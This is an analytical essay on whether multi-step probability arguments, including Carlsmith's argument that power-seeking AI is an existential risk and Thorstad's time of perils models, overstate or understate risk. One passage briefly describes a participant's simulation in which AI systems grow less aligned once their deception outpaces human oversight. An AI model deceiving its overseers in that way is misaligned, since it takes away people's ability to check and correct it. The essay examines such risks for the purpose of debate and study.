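In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at about 75%, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures.

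Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* treats this as an example of a general mistake, in which a person breaks an event into stages, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number that reflects the method more than the event. Yudkowsky gives three explanations. People don't revise the later probabilities enough when they assume the earlier stages succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version, adds that Trump never had to pass Silver's final stage, a fight at the party convention, because he already had enough delegates.

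The example is weaker than it looks, because people betting in March knew how Trump had passed the first four stages, and by what margin. In August, Silver had to average over all the ways Trump might pass them, including some that would have left him barely ahead, so the right figure then could have been well below 75%. Silver later decided that his forecast had been too low. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as writing that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate, though those figures still meant that Trump would probably lose.

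Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning in this way. He also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had used conditional probabilities, saw only one significant route to revival, and had wanted the answer to be high. He admitted that his original version had included so many miscellaneous ways to fail that they added up to 75%. But he thought that listing the stages generally improves an estimate, and pointed out that businesses do it successfully to predict how many website visitors will buy something. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

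These are good reasons not to call the method itself a fallacy. But a business can count how many visitors pass each stage, and Good Judgment forecasters soon learned whether they were right. Nobody has comparable data for premises 3 to 5 of Carlsmith's argument.

### When the replies to the objection succeed

One reply is that the steps are correlated, which can change the answer greatly. Suppose that Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Without knowing which he is or how he did at earlier stages, we would give him a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying those six figures gives 1.6%, but this ignores what his early successes would show about his strength. His chance of passing all six is about 27%, because he has a 50% chance of being strong, and a strong candidate passes all six 53% of the time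 (0.9<sup>6</sup>). Once he has passed four stages, he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of passing the last two is 81%.

This reply does not work against someone who has already allowed for the correlation. Carlsmith tried to, so his critics have to show that he allowed for too little. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues this in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. If the first few steps of a prediction come true, he says, whoever made it probably understood something relevant, so the remaining steps deserve much more confidence. He also thinks it unlikely that an AI system could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. If so, premise 5 should be much more probable once premise 4 is true. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of raising his probability for premise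 5 for this reason. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double his total to 10%. But he saw little connection between some of the other uncertainties, such as how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to control.

The reply that several routes lead to one outcome succeeds only if the other routes are likely enough to matter. For example, Carlsmith's figures imply a 31% chance that premises 1 and 2 are true and premise 3 is false, meaning that safe systems are not much harder to build than unsafe ones. If developers still caused a catastrophe in one such case out of 20, the total probability of catastrophe would rise by 1.6 percentage points. Carlsmith argues that, for most of his premises, there are few routes to catastrophe in which the premise is false. For instance, almost any story in which AI permanently disempowers humanity includes a trillion dollars of damage.

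*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that counting routes can also mislead in the other direction. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, give a 65% chance that at least one happens. The arithmetic is the same as in the critics' opening ten-step argument, but here it makes the conclusion seem more likely rather than less. If people are reluctant to give any route a probability near zero, a pessimist can raise the total by thinking of more routes.

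Soares mainly objects to splitting an argument into steps. If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step, the final probability drifts towards one in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of steps. This is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between them, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects Carlsmith's choice of format.

A consistent person gives an event the same probability whether or not it is split into steps. Someone who thinks an event is 50% likely and splits it into equally likely steps should give each of two steps about 71%, or each of six steps about 89%. If the probability of each step doesn't rise as the steps become smaller, splitting the event has lowered the overall estimate.

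Carlsmith had applied a version of this test to himself. In an appendix he merged the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The total hardly changed, whereas pure drift would have multiplied it by eight. He admits this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. Soares tried both versions with his own figures, got 77% from three premises and 69% from six, and concluded that even he had not fully escaped the fallacy. The number of premises explains only a small part of the gap between the two men. On the same three premises, Carlsmith gets about 5% and Soares 77%, mainly because they disagree about how hard AI is to control and how well the world would respond.

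Soares adds that survival may also need several things to go right. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these would give survival a chance of only 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that people might not need all three to survive, for instance if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. He also thinks multiplying is right for claims that really do consist of many separate parts, such as a prediction that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) built a probabilistic model on Carlsmith's argument. The people who discussed it with them thought Carlsmith's format was biased towards optimism, but that replacing it with a list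 of conditions for survival would create a bias towards pessimism.

### One long argument or many limited ones

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposes a way to act on long arguments without trusting them too much. He describes two ways of making decisions. A sequence thinker makes a best guess about each question in a single chain and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs the resulting recommendations against one another.

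Karnofsky's illustration compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people settle space. The sequence thinker estimates the lives that each charity saves per dollar, then reduces each estimate to allow for doubts. Halving the vaccine estimate twice leaves a quarter of it. The space estimate falls by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer vaccines, and 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record, which leaves one part in 8,000. But the space charity still has the higher estimate if its original figure was more than 2,000 times that of the vaccine charity, and anyone who counts future lives as Bostrom did in "Astronomical Waste" can easily produce a difference of that size.

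The cluster thinker considers the same facts but limits the influence of any shaky perspective, however extreme its conclusion. If an uncertain argument implies that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, Karnofsky gives it no more weight than if it had implied that animal welfare was ten times as promising. Suppose three solid considerations each favour the vaccine charity by a factor of ten, and one shaky calculation favours the space charity by a factor of 100,000. Multiplying everything together favours space by 100 to one. If the shaky calculation is capped at a factor of ten, the vaccines win by 100 to one.

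Karnofsky expects cluster thinking to produce better decisions, largely because one badly wrong probability can make a chain of reasoning unreliable. He cites Robin Hanson's case for signing up for cryonics, which depends on ten propositions, each of which Hanson thought 50% to 80% likely. Even at 80% each, the chance that all ten are true is only 11%. If one proposition's probability should have been one in 100,000, that chance falls to about one in 750,000. Overlooking a condition or overrating a step usually makes an unconventional plan look better than it is, so corrections tend to favour conventional plans. Karnofsky also notes that successful forecasters generally combine several models and do not let one dominate.

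But Karnofsky thinks sequence thinking is probably scarcer than cluster thinking. It makes assumptions visible, so other people can dispute them, and it can reveal that one consideration is far more important than the rest. He observes that sequence thinkers often ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but eventually understand it more deeply, while cluster thinkers start with reasonable opinions and improve less. He would use long arguments to explore and learn, but weigh several limited perspectives when deciding. On this view, "Astronomical Waste" is valuable exploration, and Bostrom went wrong only if he expected readers to act on that argument alone.

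Cluster thinking has its own version of the splitting problem. The method doesn't specify how to count perspectives, so a person can outvote a strong argument by dividing one objection into three. Expert opinion, common practice and a charity's reputation may all come from the same few people. Limiting the weight of uncertain arguments will also sometimes suppress a correct one, and most warnings about unprecedented events begin as uncertain arguments.

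Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at GiveWell, suggested a more definite starting point, and Karnofsky acknowledges the overlap with his own view. Beckstead proposed using common sense as a prior, the probability a person gives a claim before considering a new argument. He would start from what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence, and depart from it only as far as the argument justifies. Suppose these people would give a claim a 1% chance, and someone would be ten times as likely to find such a good argument for it if it were true as if it were false. Its probability should then rise to about 9%, though someone who considered only the argument might have accepted the claim outright.

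The weakness of this method is that trustworthy people often have no considered opinion about subjects such as machine goals or the settlement of galaxies, and their silence shouldn't be counted as a 1% estimate. The discussants of the model based on Carlsmith's argument proposed a similar method that gives equal weight to the model's result and to outside evidence, such as market interest rates, which they said point to a lower risk. This is easier to apply than an appeal to common sense, but someone still has to choose the outside evidence and justify the equal weights.

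### Cowen's demand for a model

In April 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained that people worried about AI relied on long verbal arguments when they should have built formal models. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that natural selection would probably favour AI systems over humans, and put the probability of doom above 80%. In his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not built a model, as evolutionary biologists and economists routinely do. He wanted the model to include the simple fact that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, so for a while AI will evolve to please people. He also wanted it to include people's ability to reward AI systems for good work and stop investing in those that shirk, much as employers do.

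A small model shows what Cowen's request could add. If users make two copies of each helpful system for every copy of a ruthless one, the helpful systems gain on the ruthless ones by a factor of about 1,000 after ten rounds of copying. If instead users can't tell the two kinds apart, and ruthless systems earn their owners enough extra money to get 10% more copies, the ruthless systems gain by a factor of more than 100 after 50 rounds. Both results follow from natural selection, so Hendrycks and Cowen could each find a model that supports his view. The model shows that much depends on whether users can recognise ruthlessness, which someone could then investigate, but it doesn't show who is right.

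The next month, on the podcast EconTalk, Cowen broadened the complaint. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a discussion among effective altruists, quotes him as saying that in 20 years of serious talk "there isn't a single model done". He said that for COVID and climate change, people could examine and judge models and test them against data. Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, adds that he found people worried about AI too ready to reduce freedom over a risk that is far from certain.

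This was an overstatement, but Cowen was right that nobody had a generally accepted model of the whole process that could be compared with data. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines two formal models of why machines might seek power, one published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares in 2015 and the other by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Other researchers had modelled how automation might speed up economic growth. These models cover separate parts of the argument. The growth models do not predict human extinction, and Thorstad sets out five challenges to the theorems about power.

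One participant offered Carlsmith's argument as a model, but doubted that Cowen would like it. It has probabilities but lacks what Cowen had asked for, an account of how people and machines respond to one another. Another participant built a simulation in which AI systems at first became better aligned with human wishes, then rapidly less so once their skill at deception exceeded people's ability to oversee them. This participant reported that Cowen agreed the simulation was interesting but not real evidence. A third objected that so little is known about future AI that any mathematical model would be a pretence of knowledge.

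That objection applies to anyone who treats the output of such a model as a forecast, but also to people who reach the same forecast in words. Hendrycks reached his figure of more than 80% without equations, which doesn't make it any better supported. Someone who builds a formal model has to state assumptions that readers may not notice in a long essay.

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked a different part of Cowen's position. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accused Cowen of arguing that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. Alexander is right that the lack of a model does not make the probability of disaster low. But it does not support an estimate of 80% either, so Cowen's question to Hendrycks is still fair. Cowen objects to the later steps of the argument, not to the claim that AI may advance quickly. According to the Cato Institute's *AI must we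 act now*, he has signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

### How much confidence a long argument can support

An argument with many steps can still be reliable. A thousand-step mathematical proof can deserve more trust than a two-step argument about politics, because mathematicians, and now computers, can check each step. If a thousand independent steps are each 99.99% reliable, the chance that all of them are sound is about 90%. If each is 99% reliable, the chance is about one in 23,000. Carlsmith assigns his steps probabilities ranging from 40% to 95%, and he has no comparable way to check them.

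So the objection counts mainly against high estimates. Someone who thinks catastrophe requires all six of Carlsmith's premises to be true, and gives it an 80% chance, must be about 96% sure of each premise on average. That requires strong evidence about how well developers will control systems that do not exist yet. A low estimate is compatible with much more doubt about the premises, and the risk may still be serious. Carlsmith called it "disturbingly substantive" when his figure was 5%.

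These limits apply only to the premises that an author writes down. Leaving out a premise in effect assigns it a probability of 100%, and many arguments for putting existential risk first do this with the time of perils hypothesis. Correcting other omissions may reverse the advice instead of weakening it.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the FHI researcher said he was uneasy about telling people who were already doing good work on something else to switch to AI, and wanted much more thorough analysis of the arguments first. A 5% chance of catastrophe is ample reason to fund that analysis, but a weaker reason for thousands of people to change careers based on an argument that few of them have checked.

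## Small probabilities, large stakes and errors in the argument

Many arguments for putting existential risk first multiply a small probability by an enormous stake, and a mistake in either number can change the answer a thousandfold. FHI researchers raised this problem about other people's calculations years before critics raised it about FHI's own. As physicists prepared to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked in *Probing the Improbable* how far to trust a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion.

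### When the safety report may be wrong

Such a report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. In the paper's example, P(X|A) is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The first product is about 10<sup>−9</sup> and the second is 10<sup>−6</sup>. The probability of catastrophe is therefore just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from model error, the chance that the theory, model or calculation behind an estimate is itself wrong, so a more precise version of the same calculation would hardly help.

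Flaws are common enough for this to matter. One analysis of medical research estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues give examples of how each part of an argument can fail. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physical theory of his day did not include radioactive heat. The designers of a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric ones.

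The paper's main case is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars we see, and a 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. That analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis reported.

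The safety argument was in fact flawed. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to consider the question would be living on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier estimate.

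Physicists offered three arguments that black holes made by the collider near Geneva would not be dangerous, each needed only if the one before it fails. Any black hole the machine made should evaporate at once. One that didn't evaporate should be unable to shed its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. A stable, uncharged one would either grow too slowly to matter or would have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues approve of this layering but do not think it settles whether the collider is safe. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so if society accepts no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the second product in the formula must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it overly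 bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

That figure, P(X|not A), is the weak point of the paper's method. If a proof of safety fails, we return roughly to the probability we would have given before reading it, and for many imagined disasters that is far below 0.15%. The paper acknowledges that hardly anyone knows what value to use, and it offers no general way to find one. Its practical advice is better. It recommends that researchers look for arguments that would not fail together, have other people repeat the calculations, and check whether the same model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. It also recommends that one team try to estimate the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real. Finally, the paper applies its formula to its own reasoning. If there is a 90% chance that this reasoning is wrong and the one-in-a-billion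 figure should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

Allowing for model error moves extreme probabilities towards the middle, so it raises a one-in-a-billion estimate and lowers a 99.9% one, but hardly changes a figure like Carlsmith's 5%. It also does little to weaken a case based on astronomical stakes. Suppose a calculation shows that some action will save 10<sup>20</sup> lives in expectation, but there is only one chance in a thousand that the calculation is sound. That much doubt would ruin the case for an ordinary charity, but this action would still save 10<sup>17</sup> lives in expectation, provided that it does no comparable harm if the calculation is wrong.

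### What a century of safety is worth

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, looks for the error in the estimate of the stakes. He accepts that future people count fully and that expected value is the right guide. For the sake of argument, he also accepts a 20% risk of extinction this century, close to the 19% median from FHI's 2008 survey. His starting model comes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

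Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and that every century brings the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

If *r* is 20%, the whole future is worth only 4*v*. Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. Surviving secures the value of this century and the expected value of everything after it, which together come to *v* + *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* = *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is therefore

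*fr* × *v* ÷ *r* = *fv*.

The risk cancels out, so cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.1*v*, or ten years of human life at its present scale, whether the cut is from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. A tenth of a higher risk is a larger reduction, but the people saved are also more likely to die in the next disaster. No reduction in this century's risk can be worth more than *v*. Bostrom reached much larger numbers in "Astronomical Waste" because he imagined a policy that raises the chance of eventual settlement by a whole percentage point. No action this century can do that if every later century is just as dangerous.

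Thorstad then makes the model more generous. If the value of each century grows in proportion to time, a 10% cut is worth 0.5*v* at a risk of 20%, and 50*v* at a risk of 0.2%. If it grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5*v* and 49,950*v*. With no growth, an action that cut the risk by 10% in every century would be worth five-ninths of *v* at a risk of 20%. In all these versions, people who think the danger is high should value reducing it less than people who think it is low.

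The result is very different under the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose that risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth *v* ÷ 0.0001, or 10,000*v*, and the same 10% cut gains 0.02 × 10,000*v* = 200*v*, which is 2,000 times as much as before. The table shows how the gain depends on how long the high risk lasts and how far it then falls. The figures for two centuries or more come from *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, and those for one century follow from the same formula.

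| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* |

Drafts of both papers contain an unintended example of model error. Their text gives the gain as 160*v* for two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, but the correct figure is 16*v*.

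### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad considers several reasons to expect lasting safety and finds each too weak. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that even perfect unity would not give humanity enough reason to reduce the risk. A country with 5% of the world's people already bears 5% of the loss from extinction, so uniting it with the rest would multiply its reason to act by at most 20, but the hypothesis requires risk to fall by a factor of thousands.

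The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a growth model in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. But in the model consumption causes the risk, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, whereas the same people who worry about extinction complain that governments spend far too little.

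Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but this protection would barely reduce total existential risk. Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could end the perils by managing every other danger, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a serious gap, because many of his opponents rely on that possibility. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell mentions it in *X-risk agnosticism*, where he imagines a benevolent AI that detects threats much better than human police can. He also suggests that humanity might spread so widely that no disaster could reach every settlement before the surviving ones had founded more. Chappell calls both routes speculative and does not claim that either is the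 most likely outcome.

### Thorstad's three mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that a published estimate by Bostrom confuses two kinds of risk. In 2013 Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this calculation requires a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance that catastrophe strikes at some point in the billion years, while people today can mainly affect period risk, the chance that it strikes in their own century. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting the full billion years, the risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century. If the risk is now 20%, it would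 have to fall by a factor of about 100,000. Bostrom's figure could still be right if later centuries turn out to be safe anyway, so this objection also depends on whether we live in a time of perils.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning everything else that might kill the people an action saves. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose 2017 paper Thorstad describes as the most cited on existential risk from biology, imagined spending $250 billion to cut that risk by 1%. In one estimate, they assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with ten billion people, and found a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If all dangers together bring a 20% risk of extinction every century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the money lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises further, to $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark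 for the best health charities is about $100.

At a background risk of 1%, however, the cost stays at $18 to $50 if the spending lowers biological risk in every century. The result is also very sensitive to how much risk a given sum removes. In the estimate above, $250 billion lowers the chance of extinction this century by only about one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending has at least one chance in 100,000 of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. With that lower bound, ten billion people and a 20% risk in every century, Thorstad's model gives a cost of about $20 per year of life, which is lower than the health charities' cost even without a time of perils. The model therefore allows a strong, though not astronomical, case for reducing existential risk, but that case needs evidence about what the money would achieve.

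The remaining mistake Thorstad identifies is treating the number of people a place could support as a forecast of how many will live there. Women in most rich countries already have fewer than two children on average. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility around the world settles at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, whereas MacAskill's illustration of the future has 50 million billion.

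He finds a similar problem in a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a million dollars spent preventing extinction does more good than the same sum spent on health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that each new colony needs a thousand years to fill up before it sends out settlers, which slows the expansion to one two-hundredth of the speed of light. This lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century.

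These population figures are also forecasts of the distant future. Geruso and Spears extend a decades-old trend over two millennia, so Masrani's warning that trends can stop applies to them as much as to longtermists. Thorstad acknowledges that the projections may be wrong, and he leaves out minds in computers, whose numbers need not depend on people wanting children. His evidence shows that nobody should assume a full galaxy by default, but it is much too weak to establish that the future population will be small.

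### One per cent of an enormous number

In May 2025 Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, put that question to the effective altruism movement. The most important reply uses FHI's own idea about model error. A person who thinks Thorstad's model is probably right should still allow for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose someone is 99% sure that risk will stay at 20% for ever and gives 1% to the version of the time of perils in which it falls to 0.01% after this century. The expected gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then

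0.99 × 0.1*v* + 0.01 × 200*v* ≈ 2.1*v*.

This is 21 times the gain in the simple model, and almost all of it comes from the hypothesis the person considers very unlikely. A credence of about one in 2,000 would double the simple model's gain.

Richard Yetter Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) makes this a general rule. Thorstad's 2022 paper called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that pessimism about risk may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing it. Chappell answers that a hypothesis can be probably false and still make the expected stakes enormous. One credible model with enormous stakes is enough, however many other models imply low stakes, unless an equally credible model has equally large stakes in the opposite direction. To show that the expected stakes are low, he argues, a critic has to show that every high-stakes model is vanishingly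 improbable.

He is right about the logic. Much then depends on where the 1% comes from and what it is the probability of. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, argues that constant risk is the wrong default assumption. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, last as long as the weapons exist, but others belong to a transition that humanity goes through only once, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI. Its author gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that the figure was a subjective judgment.

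A commenter on Chappell's post argued that believers in lasting safety are the overconfident ones, because they must give some later century an absurdly small risk of extinction, but withdrew the objection after realising that the risk only has to fall in proportion to the time already survived. Suppose the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven in the one after, and so on. No century looks implausibly safe, yet the expected length of the future is infinite. But the sum behind that expectation grows extremely slowly. Over a billion years it comes to about 58 centuries, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.5*v*. The value is astronomical only if later centuries are also much better than this one. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, the same cut is worth about a million *v*.

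Our estimate of the risk might fall each century only because surviving is evidence that a constant risk was small all along. In that case the cut is still worth just 0.1*v*, because its value is *fv* at every constant level of risk. Chappell therefore needs some credence that the risk itself will fall, not just uncertainty about how large it is.

### The dispute of December 2025

On 7 December 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argued in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that Thorstad's corrections are far too small to matter. If there is a 10% chance that humanity can ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first, the value of preventing a catastrophe is divided by 100. But even a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> happy people, one of Bostrom's estimates, gives an expected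 number of 10<sup>48</sup>. Reducing the risk by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> then adds 10<sup>28</sup> expected lives, or 10<sup>26</sup> after the division. Bentham's Bulldog adds that a civilisation doomed to end in 10,000 years might still create immense value first, for instance by running huge numbers of happy minds on computers.

The blogger distrusts any argument in which the probability of a future falls in proportion to its size, so that the two cancel, and thinks that any doubt about such an argument is enough to defeat it. But probability can fall this way without a strange coincidence. In the example with risks of one in five, one in six and so on, the chance of surviving for a very long time is roughly inversely proportional to that time. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* also suggests that the expected value of the future is infinite, because there is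 some chance of creating infinitely many happy minds. One reader replied that every action then has infinite expected value. Buying bed nets also has some tiny chance of helping to bring about an infinite future, so infinite expected value can't be a reason to think that preventing extinction is better.

Thorstad answered both writers on 26 December. He called their move the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone defends a bold claim about the future by giving it a probability such as 1%, without much new evidence, and then relies on the size of the stakes. He compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward is worth taking. Critics of the wager reply that it is just as easy to imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad imagined a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very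 long time. He would give such a story a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>, since there are countless detailed stories about the future and most can't be true together.

The time of perils hypothesis, he says, combines the strong claims that risk is now extremely high, that it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low, without exception, for perhaps a million years. He does not find it obvious that the combination deserves a credence of 1%, or even one in 100,000. He also warns that nobody can use the gambit many times. If a project looks a million times better than its rivals, but its defenders fall back on a 1% credence in lasting safety, another 1% for a huge population and another 1% for a disputed moral theory, these multiply to one in a million and cancel the advantage.

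Chappell objected that Thorstad had misread him. He said that his 1% figure was an illustration, and that his point was that it is a mistake to calculate from only the most likely model. He added that Thorstad was not entitled to treat his own low probability as the default and place the whole burden of proof on others. Thorstad replied that philosophers already understand expected value and that the debate should be about the probabilities.

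By then they disagreed about little except the probability. The comparison with Carol is unfair to the time of perils, because people have proposed ways in which risk might fall and, as one participant pointed out, most people want it to. But Thorstad's demand for evidence is more reasonable the more ambitious the claim is. A person might reasonably give a 10% chance to risk falling to 1% after this century, a 1% chance to its falling to 0.1%, and a 0.1% chance to its falling to 0.01%. According to the first column of the table, each of these adds 0.2*v* to the value of the 10% cut. Together they add 0.6*v*, several times the simple model's 0.1*v* but well short of 2.1*v* and far from astronomical. Chappell's larger result requires giving the most extreme version as much credence as a far more modest one.

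### Pascal's mugging

If a tiny chance of a vast benefit can outweigh everything else, anyone can exploit this by promising enough. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presents it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over the next day. Pascal refuses because he sees only one chance in a thousand of getting back ten times the money, and a much smaller chance of getting back 2,000 times as much. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the man has them and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

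All the numbers are finite, so Pascal can't attribute the problem to the paradoxes of infinity. His first refusal, in which he lowered the probability as the promised sum rose, suggests a better response. He could have done the same with happy days, but he named a probability before he heard the size of the offer and kept to it.

Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, rebuilds Pascal's mugging from the literature on existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a deadly plague is coming, and that only the price of one more pint will keep the brewery's vaccine laboratory running. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the rest of the story one in a million. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. The descendant objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, but the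 pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation. The stranger calls this 200 days, but he assumes a life lasts 20,000 days, so the correct figure is 2,000.

Thorstad's simple model deals with this mugger quite well. With a billion people alive at a time and a 20% risk in every century, preventing the plague secures only four or five more centuries. The £2 pint then buys about four hours of life in expectation, which is poor value compared with bed nets. The descendant loses to the mugger because he allows a 1% chance that humanity will last the full billion years, the same credence that Chappell's argument needs. Anyone who accepts that 1% therefore needs a different reason to refuse the mugger.

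In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell says that people may give a claim a vanishingly small probability when they sincerely think it deserves one. He is inclined to dismiss muggers this way. He considers lasting safety far more credible than anything a mugger says, but he rejects the fanatical conclusion that nearly all the world's resources should go to preventing extinction. Thorstad would apply the same scepticism to the time of perils hypothesis until someone offers better evidence. Both therefore rely on judging how plausible a claim is, without a formula for doing so.

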